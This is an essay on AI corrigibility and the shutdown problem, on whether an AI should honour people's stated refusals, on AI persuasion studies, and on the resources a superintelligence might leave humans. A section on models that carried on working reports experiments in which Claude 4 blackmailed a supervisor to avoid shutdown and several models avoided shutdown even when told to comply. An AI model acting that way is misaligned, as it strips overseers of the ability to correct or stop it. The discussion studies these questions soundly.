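*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that an agent maximising a single stream of reward can't meet every condition for corrigibility across a whole class of problems, whatever its reward function. In these problems, the agent can shut itself down for good or tamper with the reward to make it permanently larger. The result does not rule out agents that keep safety and usefulness as separate scores instead of adding them together.

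### Indifference to a longer life

The philosopher Elliott Thornley reached a similar conclusion from fairly ordinary assumptions about rational choice, such as that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C does not prefer C to A. Thorstad (2026) sets out the theorem in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. An agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the shutdown button stays unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and an agent that prefers what it expects after a press will try to cause one. The theorem also assumes that the agent cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself.

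Thornley therefore proposed agents that have no preference between a longer life and a shorter one. They have preferences between lives of equal length, so they still try to do well in whatever time they get. In 2026, Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested this idea by training agents to collect coins on a small grid, where they could press a button to delay their shutdown. The training rewarded the agents for being equally likely to live for each possible length of time, and for collecting as many coins as they could in that time. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly.

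Thorstad objects that this gives up too much. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short life and a hundred in a long one. The indifferent agent chooses each length half the time and collects ½ × 1 + ½ × 100 = 50.5 coins on average, while an ordinary agent delays its shutdown and collects all hundred. Both agents collect every coin available in the time they have. If the coins were visits to treat Ana's back, she would have good reason to prefer the ordinary agent. Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure of usefulness differs from the word's usual meaning.

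The loss may be worth accepting if it means people can always stop the AI. But Thorstad doubts that designers need such an unusual agent, because an AI can learn from a request to stop. His dog wants to eat the disgusting things it picks up on walks, but drops them when told to. Similarly, an AI might generally prefer to keep running, yet take an urgent request to shut down as evidence that it was about to do something terrible. The off-switch game uses similar reasoning, which works as long as the AI cares about what people want.

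Thorstad's defence helps someone the AI is about to hurt more than someone who simply doesn't want it there, because he asks whether people could stop an AI whose actions would lead to a catastrophe. Cleo isn't warning of a catastrophe when she asks the AI to shut down, and the AI already knows her reasons. If it put great weight on Ana's treatment, it could take Cleo's request entirely seriously and still stay on.

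### Models that carried on working

Thorstad also finds the experimental evidence of resistance to shutdown weaker than it first appears. In one test, researchers gave Anthropic's Claude 4 fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

In a larger study, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs and went on to further problems. When told to comply with the shutdown, o3 still avoided it in 2 per cent of runs, GPT-5 in none and Grok 4 in 72 per cent. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when the researchers told it that shutting down took priority over every other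 instruction.

A team at Google DeepMind then found that the resistance disappeared in three leading models if the instructions explained how to shut down, or if the models were told that a more capable system would replace them. This suggests that the models were mostly trying to finish their task, and that clear instructions can prevent such resistance. However, these models date from 2025, and Thorstad points out that no serious harm was at stake in the maths test.

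Another worry is that training can't cover every situation. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assumed that an AI is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its behaviour in training, and showed that in some new situations most of those goals would favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad thinks the assumption is wrong because models learn general lessons. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one.

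### Who holds the switch

Even if engineers do build a fully corrigible AI, it could still manipulate Ben. Soares and colleagues' conditions all concern the AI's programmers, so they forbid it to manipulate the programmers but not anyone else. The AI could get Ben's daughter to bring up his hip after a fall, and it would stop only if the programmers noticed and objected.

The people who control a corrigible AI can also remove protection that it would otherwise have given Ben. Suppose the AI has learned to leave him alone, but the council that controls it decides that everyone must have treatment. A corrigible AI would let the council change its goal and would then treat him. An AI that resisted would protect Ben from the council, but it would resist just as firmly if the council were trying to correct its mistaken belief that Ben secretly wanted the operation. Ben is safer with a corrigible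 AI only if the AI's mistakes are a greater threat to him than the council's decisions.

Cleo's position depends even more on who can switch the AI off. It stays on if only Ana can, but if every resident can, Cleo or Dov will do so at once, just as either could have vetoed a bargain that needed everyone's consent.

Each resident could instead have a switch that stopped the AI only in their own affairs. This would suit Ben because he could press it whenever something bothered him, without defining a boundary in advance. But he would have to know the AI was involved, and he might not suspect it if the suggestion came from his daughter. Cleo's switch would keep the AI out of her kitchen but leave it running the rest of the town.

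### "Never" and "not yet"

Cleo would say that people shouldn't be arguing about off switches at all, because nobody has the right to put a machine in charge of her town without her agreement. She doesn't think she should have to prove that it would treat her badly, since it would still rule her even if it treated her well.

Yudkowsky and Soares also want to stop people building superintelligence, but for a different reason. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that anyone who built it with present methods would kill everybody. *Aligned to whom?*, on the book's website, accepts that people disagree deeply about values, but says the question of whose values to use is moot for now because engineers can't yet give an AI any particular goal.

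Yudkowsky and Soares also think the question does harm, because it makes superintelligence look like a prize for whoever builds it first. They would rather win support for an international ban from people who agree only that they want to live. If people ever learn to aim a superintelligence, they suggest basing its goal on the extrapolated volition of every living human. They think many people who disagree could settle on this, though they don't consider it ideal.

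If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the case of Ben's hip hardly matters, because the AI would never have the goal its makers intended. But they are Cleo's allies only for now. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky writes that they would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own. They want people to take the time to build such minds properly, whereas Cleo would object just as much to an AI that worked perfectly.

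A ban could stay in force until the public wanted to lift it. If a majority could lift it, Cleo might eventually lose, but she would at least have had a vote before the AI existed. If everyone had to agree, she could keep the ban in place for as long as she lived, and Ana might never get her treatment.

### The cost of waiting

Ana loses eight points for each year without the AI's help, and someone with a fatal illness could die during a delay. Yudkowsky answers that such people lose nothing by waiting if the AI would have killed them anyway, and that medical research can continue in the meantime with the help of AI systems built only for that purpose. He also recommends preserving the brains of people who die, in the hope that later medicine can revive them. He adds that nobody has asked the sick or their families whether they want the families put in danger for the chance of a cure.

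Whether it is worth delaying such an AI depends on how dangerous it is. About 60 million of the world's eight billion people die each year. Even if an AI could prevent all those deaths, a year's delay would mean the deaths of about 0.75 per cent of the people alive today. Counting only the lives of people alive today, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points. Yudkowsky thinks the danger is so great that careful work could easily reduce it by more than that. Someone who was confident that the first attempt would succeed would think the delay let people die without making anyone safer.

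Banning an AI raises the same problem of consent as building one. Nobody asked Ana's family whether they would accept the risk of an AI, but a ban would also make Ana wait without her consent.

AI built only for medicine might give the residents a good part of what they want. Partial relief from her back pain is worth 7 to Ana. If Cleo objects to being governed by a machine but not to better medical software, she keeps her 10. Ben keeps his 8 because nobody bothers him. Dov, who has 3 when Ana thrives and 5 when she struggles, might have 4. The total is 29, compared with 25 for having no AI and 22 for voluntary help from the value-satisfying one. Only Dov is worse off than with no AI, by one point. This result depends on narrow systems being good enough to help Ana, and they would not help a patient whose illness only a superintelligence could cure.

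### People who refuse the ban

Suppose Fay wants to build a powerful AI in her garage, and she refuses the ban as firmly as Ben refuses treatment. To enforce it, somebody would have to search her garage and take her computers. The objectors, who don't want anyone to govern them without their consent, would then be governing Fay without hers.

If Ana's machine might kill everyone, stopping her is like stopping a neighbour from storing dynamite, which few people would call meddling. If it would safely help only her, the case for stopping her is much weaker, because it rests on other people's dislike of what she does in her own garage. The hardest case is a safe machine that would gradually come to run the town, because Cleo has a real stake in preventing that and Ana has one in letting it happen.

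A ban in one town would also do little for Cleo if the next town built the AI. To be sure nobody was building one, the enforcers would need to be able to inspect computers in every country, including those that had never signed the agreement. That would give them a great deal of power over everyone, and some people who didn't want to be ruled by a machine might not want to be ruled by inspectors either.

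## Whether a stated refusal binds, or the one a person would give on reflection

Ben, Cleo and Fay have each refused something, but people sometimes refuse because they are frightened or misinformed, or because they have never seen what they are turning down. An AI that understood Ben well might know that he would accept its help if he had the same information it had. It would then have to choose between obeying his stated refusal and obeying the answer he would give on reflection.

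In his paper on CEV, Yudkowsky argued that a stated refusal should bind a friend, but not necessarily a genie. A friend should not act on a guess about Fred's deeper wishes unless Fred would readily agree with it, because people guess badly and are too inclined to run others' lives for their own good. If Fred says "I've heard the argument and I still disagree", the friend should stop. But Yudkowsky thought genies need different precautions. He thought that giving Fred a genie that warns him his wish is dangerous, then grants it when he orders it to stop answering back, would be hardly better than shooting him.

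The genie kills Fred by doing what he asked, whereas an AI that goes away when Ben tells it to has done nothing to him, though he may die of something it could have cured. Yudkowsky's reasons for taking Fred at his word also concern the failings of human friends, and a superintelligence might guess well and have no urge to meddle. If those were the only reasons, the AI could ignore Ben's refusal whenever it was sure enough that it had guessed right. Anyone who thinks the refusal would still bind the AI needs another reason, and the usual one is that Ben's life is his own.

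### Fear, mistakes and sour grapes

Some refusals rest on a simple mistake. If Ben turns down an injection because he wrongly thinks it contains pork gelatine, the AI only has to tell him it doesn't. Refusals caused by fear are harder to handle. A woman who wants an operation may panic at the sight of the needle and push the nurse away. She might be grateful to a nurse who held her arm, and might even ask beforehand to be held.

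Adaptation to hardship gives a stronger reason to look beyond what people say. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster called this an adaptive preference, one that has adjusted to what is possible without the person noticing. He did not have the same doubts about people who deliberately train themselves to want less. He suggested, roughly, that a preference between two things is suspect if it would reverse merely because the person's options had changed, as the fox's would if he wanted the grapes once he could reach them.

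In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum described women in southern India who were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They apparently felt no anger about it until a government programme encouraged them to see their situation differently. If an AI had asked them before the programme whether they wanted help, they might have said that things were fine.

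Nussbaum mostly wanted governments to secure opportunities that adults could then decline. She did not conclude that governments should force benefits on people. Someone who is fasting, for example, has the option to eat, which a starving person lacks. On this view, the AI should keep its help available to Ben without pressing him to take it. Adaptation can also lead people to accept help. If Ana has relied on the AI for thirty years and can no longer imagine a day without it, her contentment is as suspect as the fox's scorn for the grapes.

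### "You would have agreed"

Dworkin objected to treating imaginary consent as a kind of consent, arguing in a 1973 essay on John Rawls's theory of justice that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. He imagined owning a painting without knowing its value. He would have sold it for $100 on Monday, but on Tuesday he learns that it is worth far more. Nobody could fairly make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday because he would have agreed to on Monday.

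Dworkin knew less on Monday, whereas the imaginary Ben knows more than the real one. That makes the imaginary Ben's answer better evidence of what would be good for Ben, but it isn't permission. Doctors treat unconscious patients according to what they would probably want because they can't ask them, but Ben is awake and has answered. This matters even more for Cleo, who objects that nobody asked her before putting a machine in charge. Telling her that a wiser Cleo would have agreed doesn't answer that objection.

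Courts can question a refusal without imagining what an ideal patient would choose. In 1992 the English Court of Appeal considered the case of T, a pregnant woman injured in a car crash, who refused a blood transfusion after time alone with her mother, a Jehovah's Witness. The judges held that a competent adult may refuse treatment for good reasons, bad reasons or none, even if she will die. But they allowed the transfusion because T's mother had pressured her and hospital staff had given her misleading reassurance about the alternatives. They asked whether T herself had been free and informed enough to decide. An AI could ask the same about Ben, as long as it didn't treat every belief he had learned from his parents as a sign of pressure.

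### Which Ben to ask

Several philosophers have defined a person's good as whatever a fully informed and rational version of that person would advise them to pursue. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, by crazy88, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, and a co-author, explains why the definition relies on the ideal self's advice rather than its own desires. Someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of them would already know and would not want to look it up.

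They then apply to CEV four objections by the philosopher David Sobel. First, Ben changes over his life, so the ideal version of him at forty may disagree with the ideal version at seventy, and it is unclear which to follow. Second, the ideal Ben may have to live both a monk's life and a gambler's to compare them, but living one could make him unable to judge the other fairly. Third, he could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but remembering a life is different from living it, and the process might drive him mad. Fourth, an ideal Ben who had known something close to perfection might see the ordinary Ben as we would see ourselves after severe brain damage, and decide that he was better off dead.

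Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, examined the hope that we could take a bird's-eye view of all our possible lives. According to a review by Norlin (1995), Rosati argued that what is good for a person must connect with what that person cares about. Fully informing Ben might turn him into someone with different concerns, whose opinion would have no authority over the original Ben. Rosati also objected that these theories start from a person's present motives, when he may want to become someone with different ones. The thesis *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* answers that ideals about whom to become are themselves among a person's motives. If Ben hopes to become more devout, the informed Ben starts with that hope.

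The philosopher David Velleman pointed out in 1988 that the ideal self has to learn the facts in some form. A table of figures and a film about old age could contain the same facts but affect Ben quite differently, and the term "fully informed" doesn't specify which he has seen.

crazy88 and the co-author think the best reply is a parliament of possible Bens, in which the AI simulates versions of him that started at different ages and developed in different ways, then lets them vote and trade. This avoids the first three objections, though perhaps not the last. The two writers add that a theory of what is good must be right in every case, whereas CEV only needs a good enough estimate of what people value. That is a fair defence of CEV as a way of choosing a decent world for billions of people, but it is less reassuring to one man who is about to be given an injection he refused.

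There is also something insulting about the procedure. Suppose Ben has kept his faith for fifty years and given up a lot for it. The AI tells him that he never really held it, because he would have dropped it in some situation he has never been in. It is hard to see why an imaginary situation should reveal his values better than the life he has led, especially since he might have become more devout in a different one.

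Defenders of extrapolation can answer that Fred really wants the diamond, not the box he asks for, and that a clever helper often needn't overrule anybody. Yudkowsky's list of options included quietly moving the diamond into the box Fred chose. But it is hard to think of an equivalent for someone whose faith tells him to accept death.

### Ben and the cure for ageing

Suppose Ben is seventy, and the AI offers him an injection that would stop him ageing. He refuses because he believes God decides how long people live. The AI can predict what he would say after years of study and honest discussion.

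| Position | Informed Ben would accept | Informed Ben would still refuse | His answer depends on the order of the arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| A maximiser that scores by later preferences | Steers him towards accepting | Looks for another way to change him | Picks an order that ends in yes |
| CEV | Counts a yes, along with everyone else's wishes | Counts a no, along with everyone else's wishes | Leaves the question open if it can |
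| Harsanyi's informed preferences | Counts a yes | Counts a no | Gives no definite answer |
| A protected sphere | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Bargaining between extrapolated delegates | His delegate asks for the cure | His delegate defends his refusal | Depends on which Ben the delegate represents |
| An off switch for his own affairs | Stops when he presses it | Stops when he presses it | Stops when he presses it |

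If Ben would still refuse once informed, only the maximiser has a reason to keep trying to change his mind. The other positions may let someone else's claim outweigh his, but their supporters can't argue that he doesn't know what he wants.

If the informed Ben would accept, his reason matters. If he has misread one verse and would readily agree once somebody showed him the mistake, Yudkowsky would call that a short distance. If he would accept only after losing his faith, the distance is much longer. Yudkowsky thought that a person's present decision should count for something, but that it could be outweighed if their future self would be horrified by it. This is hard to apply to Ben, because if he refuses for good, he dies, and no future Ben is left to regret the decision.

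Adaptation is a serious possibility here too. Everyone has had to come to terms with death, and some people have probably come to think it good simply because they couldn't avoid it. But Ben can now have the cure and still doesn't want it, so he has passed at least the first part of Elster's test.

The strongest practical reason to accept his refusal is that he can take it back. He can ask for the injection at any time before he dies, and if the AI can also reverse ageing, he loses little by waiting. If it treats him now and he hates the result, he may have to live with it, because his religion may forbid suicide. This reason would be weaker if he had only a week to live.

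Ben's answer may depend on the order in which he hears the arguments. If his doctor speaks first, he might come to see the cure as ordinary medicine and his priest's warning as old-fashioned, but if the priest speaks first, the doctor might sound like a tempter. Ten arguments can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders. If only one order in a thousand led to a yes, an AI seeking a yes would still have about 3,600 to choose from. Yudkowsky accepted that the same person could reach different conclusions, and wrote in his paper that different possible future versions of Fred would probably each write a different AI.

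Knowing that the order of arguments can affect his view might make Ben less susceptible to it, but order could still decide his answer. Few of us like the idea that we hold a belief because of who spoke first, so an informed Ben would go back over the arguments until his view stopped changing. He could do this conscientiously and still settle on opposite answers depending on whether he heard the doctor or the priest first.

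### Explaining the cure and letting him choose

The obvious compromise is for the AI to explain the cure and let Ben decide, roughly as a good doctor does. This would correct his mistakes without overruling him, provided the explanation leaves him free to say no. Ben can usually resist a doctor's arguments, but an AI might be far better at arguing.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages for about 14 minutes with a person or a model arguing for it, then rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a model. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated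 to politics. Most of the human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they raised agreement, compared with control | AI's lead over them in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

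Among participants who opposed a proposal at first, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of people. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence over the control group, and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

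The AI seems to have beaten the coached debaters by making more claims, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' message length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than they did. Participants' judgments of whether their partner had lied were also almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and larger study, tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. The settings that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination would move opponents by 26.5 points, with 29.7 per cent of its claims inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average. But when they told one model to make up evidence, it was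 no more convincing. The errors may therefore be a side effect of making so many claims. If so, forbidding an AI to lie would protect Ben from false beliefs, but it might not make the AI much less persuasive.

The effects last, but they shrink. In the 2025 study, people who had talked to GPT-4o kept between 36 and 42 per cent of the change a month later. Researchers in the 2026 study went back to 2,782 participants after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

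None of this shows that an AI can talk anyone into anything. About half of the opponents held out, and most people care less about a policy proposal than Ben cares about God. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers. But they had only one short conversation, with a model far weaker than the AI Ben would face. That AI could talk to him every day and recruit his daughter.

### What a yes would be worth

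If a persuader can win over almost anyone, its success is weak evidence that it was right. Suppose half of the people who refuse the cure would be better off with it, by their own standards. A doctor persuades 60 per cent of that half and 10 per cent of the rest. Of the patients who say yes, 60 ÷ (60 + 10), or about 86 per cent, are right to. A much more persuasive machine gets a yes from 98 per cent of the first group and 90 per cent of the second. Of those who say yes to the machine, only 98 ÷ (98 + 90), or about 52 per cent, are right to, which is hardly better than the 50 per cent expected from treating people at random.

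A refusal is stronger evidence that the patient is right if it comes after talking to the AI. Among patients who still refuse after talking to the doctor, 90 ÷ (90 + 40), or about 69 per cent, are right. Among those who still refuse after talking to the AI, 10 ÷ (10 + 2), or about 83 per cent, are right. So if Ben has heard everything the AI can say and still refuses, that is a good reason to believe him.

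The problem is an AI that argues to win. An AI whose only goal was to help Ben judge well could use the same skill to persuade 98 per cent of the first group and leave the second group at 10 per cent. A yes would then be right about 91 per cent of the time. Ben can't easily tell which kind of AI he is talking to, so he needs safeguards that work with either.

A limit on attempts would help a little. If each conversation won over 48 per cent of the remaining opponents, three would win over 86 per cent, though later conversations would probably work less well because the people left would be the hardest to persuade. The limit would also have to cover indirect attempts. Otherwise, an AI allowed one conversation with Ben could then try to persuade him through his daughter.

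Slowing the AI down has better evidence, because Hackenburg and colleagues tested it. Limiting the AI to short messages at human speed removed its advantage over the coached debaters. Those debaters were still the most persuasive people in the study, so Ben would be facing the equivalent of a champion who had prepared for weeks.

A waiting period looks more promising. The injection takes a minute, so an AI that acted on Ben's yes straight away would do so when its influence on him was strongest. After five to ten months, only about a seventh of the average effect remained. If conversions faded at the same rate, which the study didn't establish, about 7 of every 100 opponents would still agree, down from 48. The AI would have to stay silent in the meantime, because otherwise it could renew the effect. Waiting would also work against people who were right to change their minds, since people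 forget good arguments too.

A neutral adviser could check the AI's claims, which the participants in these studies were bad at doing for themselves. The adviser would need the time and ability to do this, and probably an AI of their own that the first one didn't control. Ben should choose the adviser. He may well choose his priest, who isn't neutral but would at least argue the other side.

### What researchers could measure

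Experiments could settle part of the dispute. Researchers could recruit people who refuse something they could easily have, such as a hearing aid or a vaccine, present the best arguments for and against it at the same length and pace, and ask for a decision six months later. If nine in ten still refused, the stated and reflective answers would seldom conflict, and the choice between them would matter less. If most accepted and were glad a year later, the argument for explaining things to people who refuse would be much stronger. Neither result would show that anyone may overrule those who still said no.

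The same study could test whether the order of the arguments affects people's answers. A random half of the participants would first hear the case for accepting, and the other half would hear it last. If 60 per cent of one half accepted and 30 per cent of the other, the order would have determined the answers of at least 30 people in every 100. Researchers could then let everyone review the arguments for as long as they liked and see whether the gap closed. A powerful AI could try this on thousands of simulations of Ben, although crazy88 and the co-author warn that accurate simulations might be people we have obligations to.

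If the gap closed, it would make sense to talk about what someone like Ben would want on reflection. If it stayed open no matter how long people thought, many of them would have no single answer on reflection. An AI that overruled Ben by appealing to such an answer would then be choosing it for him.

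## What it costs to leave people alone, and whom that fails to satisfy

Even if the AI must respect Ben's refusal, he still needs land, food and daylight, all of which the AI could use for somebody else. If leaving them to him takes very little from other people, even an AI that gave his wishes hardly any weight might let him keep them.

As a share of what a superintelligence could reach, the cost is tiny. Earth has a radius of about 6.4 million metres and is about 150 billion metres from the Sun, so the fraction of the Sun's light that it catches is

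π × (6.4 × 10⁶)² ÷ [4π × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²] ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about one part in 2.2 billion. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a hole for Earth and keep practically everything.

### Seventy-seven dollars

Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, argues against the view that even an AI with no interest in humans would leave Earth alone because the solar system has so much else in it. He points out that Bernard Arnault has $170 billion and won't give you $77, which is the same fraction of his fortune as Earth's share of the Sun's light. If nothing on Earth matters to the AI, leaving a gap in its solar collectors for Earth's sunlight makes it slightly worse at pursuing its goal and gains it nothing. The AI could easily spare the light, just as Arnault could easily spend $77 on a cookie, but each would do so only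 if it served something they wanted.

Yudkowsky thinks that even if the AI's goal had a hundred parts, it would take people's sunlight as long as one part always gained a little from more energy. He also doubts that people could buy the sunlight back. The law of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, but it doesn't show that people could use the sunlight to make anything worth more to the AI than the sunlight itself.

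This argument concerns AIs that don't share human values, and Yudkowsky makes an exception for one that is fond of something on Earth. Such an AI could be generous even in a small solar system. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, or about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. But a value-satisfying AI might care about Ben and still take his light, because it also cares about other people who could use it.

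### Seventeen trillion points or four

Suppose the AI captures all of the Sun's output, about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, except the sunlight that reaches Earth, and divides it among eight billion people. Only a few people who refuse its help still live on Earth. Should the AI take Earth's sunlight too and share it among everyone else?

Let *r* be the power one person has, in units of 10 kilowatts, which is roughly what an American uses today for all purposes. A person's score could depend on *r* in either of these ways:

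linear: score = *r*

logarithmic: score = ln *r*

The two scales give nearly the same value to a small gain for someone with one unit, since an extra 1 per cent is worth about 0.01 points on either. They differ enormously for people who are already rich. Each person in this example has nearly five trillion units, and Earth's sunlight would add about 2,200 more.

| Gain from taking Earth's sunlight | Linear score | Logarithmic score |
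|---|---|---|
| For each person | About 2,200 points | About 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ points |
| For eight billion people | About 17 trillion points | About 3.6 points |

If losing his home would take Ben from 8 points to 0, and his points count the same as anyone else's, the AI with the logarithmic score would leave Earth its sunlight for his sake alone. The AI with the linear score would take the sunlight unless more than two trillion people would each lose as much as Ben. If Ben counted for nothing, both AIs would take it, because even the logarithmic score would rise by 3.6 points.

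Most people's wants are probably closer to the logarithmic score, since a second million pounds changes a life less than the first. But one person like Max, who gains as much from the last unit as from the first, would bring back the 17 trillion points if he got all the light. New people would have a similar effect, because the first 10 kilowatts matter as much to a newcomer as to anyone, and Earth's sunlight could supply that much to each of about 17 trillion newcomers. Leaving Ben alone therefore lowers the total score very little for an AI that serves the people who already exist, but a great deal for one that can create others and count their scores.

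Leaving Ben alone also takes a larger share of the AI's resources at the start, when it has only Earth to build on. If one person in 10,000 refused its help and each had a hectare, they would hold about one part in 19,000 of the world's land, far more than one part in 2.2 billion. A reader of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay about humanity living on a sliver of the universe's resources, worried that an AI in a hurry might use up the biosphere first. The reply was that a stingy AI could restart humanity later from genetic data and internet archives, though everyone now alive, including Ben, would have died.

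Refusers might also need more room over time. If the AI gave them all the sunlight that reaches Earth and promised to increase it in proportion to their population, they would need the Sun's entire output after 31 doublings. At one doubling every 25 years, that would take less than 800 years, so somebody would have to set a limit.

However, the people who want to stay on Earth may not be a small minority. A commenter on *on eating the sun* expects that the vast majority would want to keep living here in their physical bodies, and that if humanity remains in power, it probably won't dismantle the Sun. In that case, Ana would be the one asking others to accommodate her.

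### Whether a little kindness is enough

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has argued with Soares about whether AIs might spare people out of very slight kindness. Christiano used "kindness" to mean the share of its resources an agent would devote to helping whatever weak creatures happen to exist get what they want. He thought humans would devote much more than a millionth. Since humans are our only example of a smart mind, he found it strange to be confident that AIs would be a million times less kind, especially when they learn from imitating people. He still thought an AI takeover would have about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions.

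A billionth of the Sun's output is about twice the sunlight Earth receives. A trillionth is only about 1/450 of what Earth receives, though that is still hundreds of times the 800 gigawatts that human bodies run on. Christiano thought nobody would have to die if an AI left people a billionth. With a trillionth, he took more seriously the possibility that an AI would destroy people's bodies and keep records of their brains to run later.

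Soares agreed that a trillionth might give people an enjoyable future if the AI used it in precisely the right way, but he doubted that it would. For example, an AI might grant people's wishes, and only the most careful people would survive getting what they wished for. He also said he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the fish in the world, but not if the same $5 could instead help them grow into creatures that understood friendship. A low price doesn't protect the fish if the buyer can get something he likes better for the same money. Ben has the same problem if keeping him as he is takes the AI almost no resources, but keeping a Ben who welcomes its help would take no more.

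Christiano replied that most people who found that a creature hated their help would try something else. They would ask it what it wanted. They wouldn't need to extrapolate its volition to avoid doing something it thought was as bad as murder. Soares was more worried about creatures that agree to every step and reach an outcome they would never have chosen. The exchange moved Soares somewhat towards thinking that an unfriendly AI would keep people alive but warp them, rather than kill them.

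Christiano's reply seems right about Ben, who has made clear that he wants the AI to stay away. Another participant in the discussion similarly argued that anyone worried about getting an alien's preferences wrong could just leave the alien alone. Soares's worry applies more to Ana, because she accepts help and may keep accepting it until she becomes someone she would not have wanted to be.

### The island India leaves alone

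North Sentinel Island, in the Andaman Sea, is probably the closest existing case of people who refuse contact living beside a vastly stronger power. The island belongs to India, whose government estimates that about 50 people live there. Arab News' *Encroaching world threatens India’s last ‘uncontacted’ tribe* (2026) describes an "eyes on, hands off" policy, under which outsiders must stay five kilometres away and police patrol the sea. In 2018 the islanders shot dead John Allen Chau, an American missionary who had evaded the patrols. In 2025 police arrested a man who had landed for five minutes because he hoped to become a YouTube star.

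M. Sasikumar of the Anthropological Survey of India told The Hindu that the authorities stopped contact expeditions after 1996. They had to reconsider in 2014, when fishermen reported a forest fire on the island. Officials flew over the island and later sailed around it. They saw 16 apparently healthy people on the shore and did not land. After criticism that the authorities had been too distant, officials proposed adding "eyes on" to the "hands off" policy.

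It is unclear what they should have done if the fire had trapped everyone. An AI could at least ask Ben in advance whether it should save him from a fire, much as hospitals ask patients about resuscitation. If it never asked, it shouldn't assume that someone who refused a hip repair has also refused to be saved from an asteroid. It could deflect the asteroid far out in space without interfering in his life.

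The island is a poor guide to what people lose by refusing help. According to Survival International, a group that campaigns for indigenous peoples, contact with outsiders reduced the Great Andamanese population by as much as 99 per cent, largely through disease. Keeping strangers away may therefore be the healthiest choice for the Sentinelese, whereas Ben is turning down a cure. Ben also knows what he is refusing, and the Sentinelese may not. Anstice Justin, an anthropologist who took part in the government's missions, told Arab News that outsiders don't even know what the islanders call themselves. Justin now favours tightly regulated meetings, so that somebody can warn the islanders about the people trying to reach them.

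### Two years of high school

The Amish are a closer match for Ben because they know what their neighbours have and mostly decline it. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with three fathers from Amish churches who would not send their children, aged 14 and 15, to school after the eighth grade. State law required attendance until 16, and a county court had fined each father five dollars. The Supreme Court found that high school would gravely endanger the fathers' religion, and that another year or two of school would do little for children who were already learning farm and household work at home.

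The judges said that Henry Thoreau, who rejected the values of his society and went to live alone at Walden Pond, would not have qualified. His reasons were philosophical and personal, and the Constitution protects religion. By that test, Ben could refuse the cure for ageing on grounds of faith, but not a hip repair on the grounds that he likes managing for himself. An AI need not copy this distinction, because Ben's independence may matter as much to him as God does to his neighbour.

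Justice Douglas dissented in part, objecting that the Court had considered only the parents' wishes. Just one of the three children, Frieda Yoder, had testified, and she agreed with her father. Douglas wanted the courts to hear from the other two, since an Amish child might hope to be a pianist or an astronaut. The majority did not decide what should happen when a child wants to go to school and the parents forbid it.

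A child could lose much more than two years of school if her guardian refuses an AI's help. Suppose Ben is bringing up his nine-year-old granddaughter, Ivy. The injection against ageing can wait until she is old enough to choose it, but treatment for leukaemia can't. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the state may limit parents' power when their decisions endanger a child's health or safety. An AI could follow a similar rule, leaving Ben to decide anything that Ivy could still choose for herself later.

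But this rule would allow more interference as the AI became more capable. Once it could prevent every broken arm, letting Ivy climb a tree would count as endangering her, and Ben would have no say in her childhood. It would be better to compare her life with a decent childhood from before the AI existed. She would then get the leukaemia treatment and still be allowed to climb the tree.

### Leaving, and building something dangerous

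When Ivy grows up, she may want to leave. She would need to know there was somewhere to go, and she would need enough education to manage there. Justice White, who agreed with the majority, wrote that the case would have been very different for him if the Amish had refused all schooling.

A community can slowly disappear if enough of its members leave. Douglas cited one Amish church in Pennsylvania that had lost 30 per cent of its members. If 30 per cent of every generation left and families only replaced themselves, about 17 per cent of the original number (0.7⁵) would remain after five generations. But an expert witness in the case said that Amish numbers had grown over the previous fifty years even though many people had left, so a community can survive losses like these.

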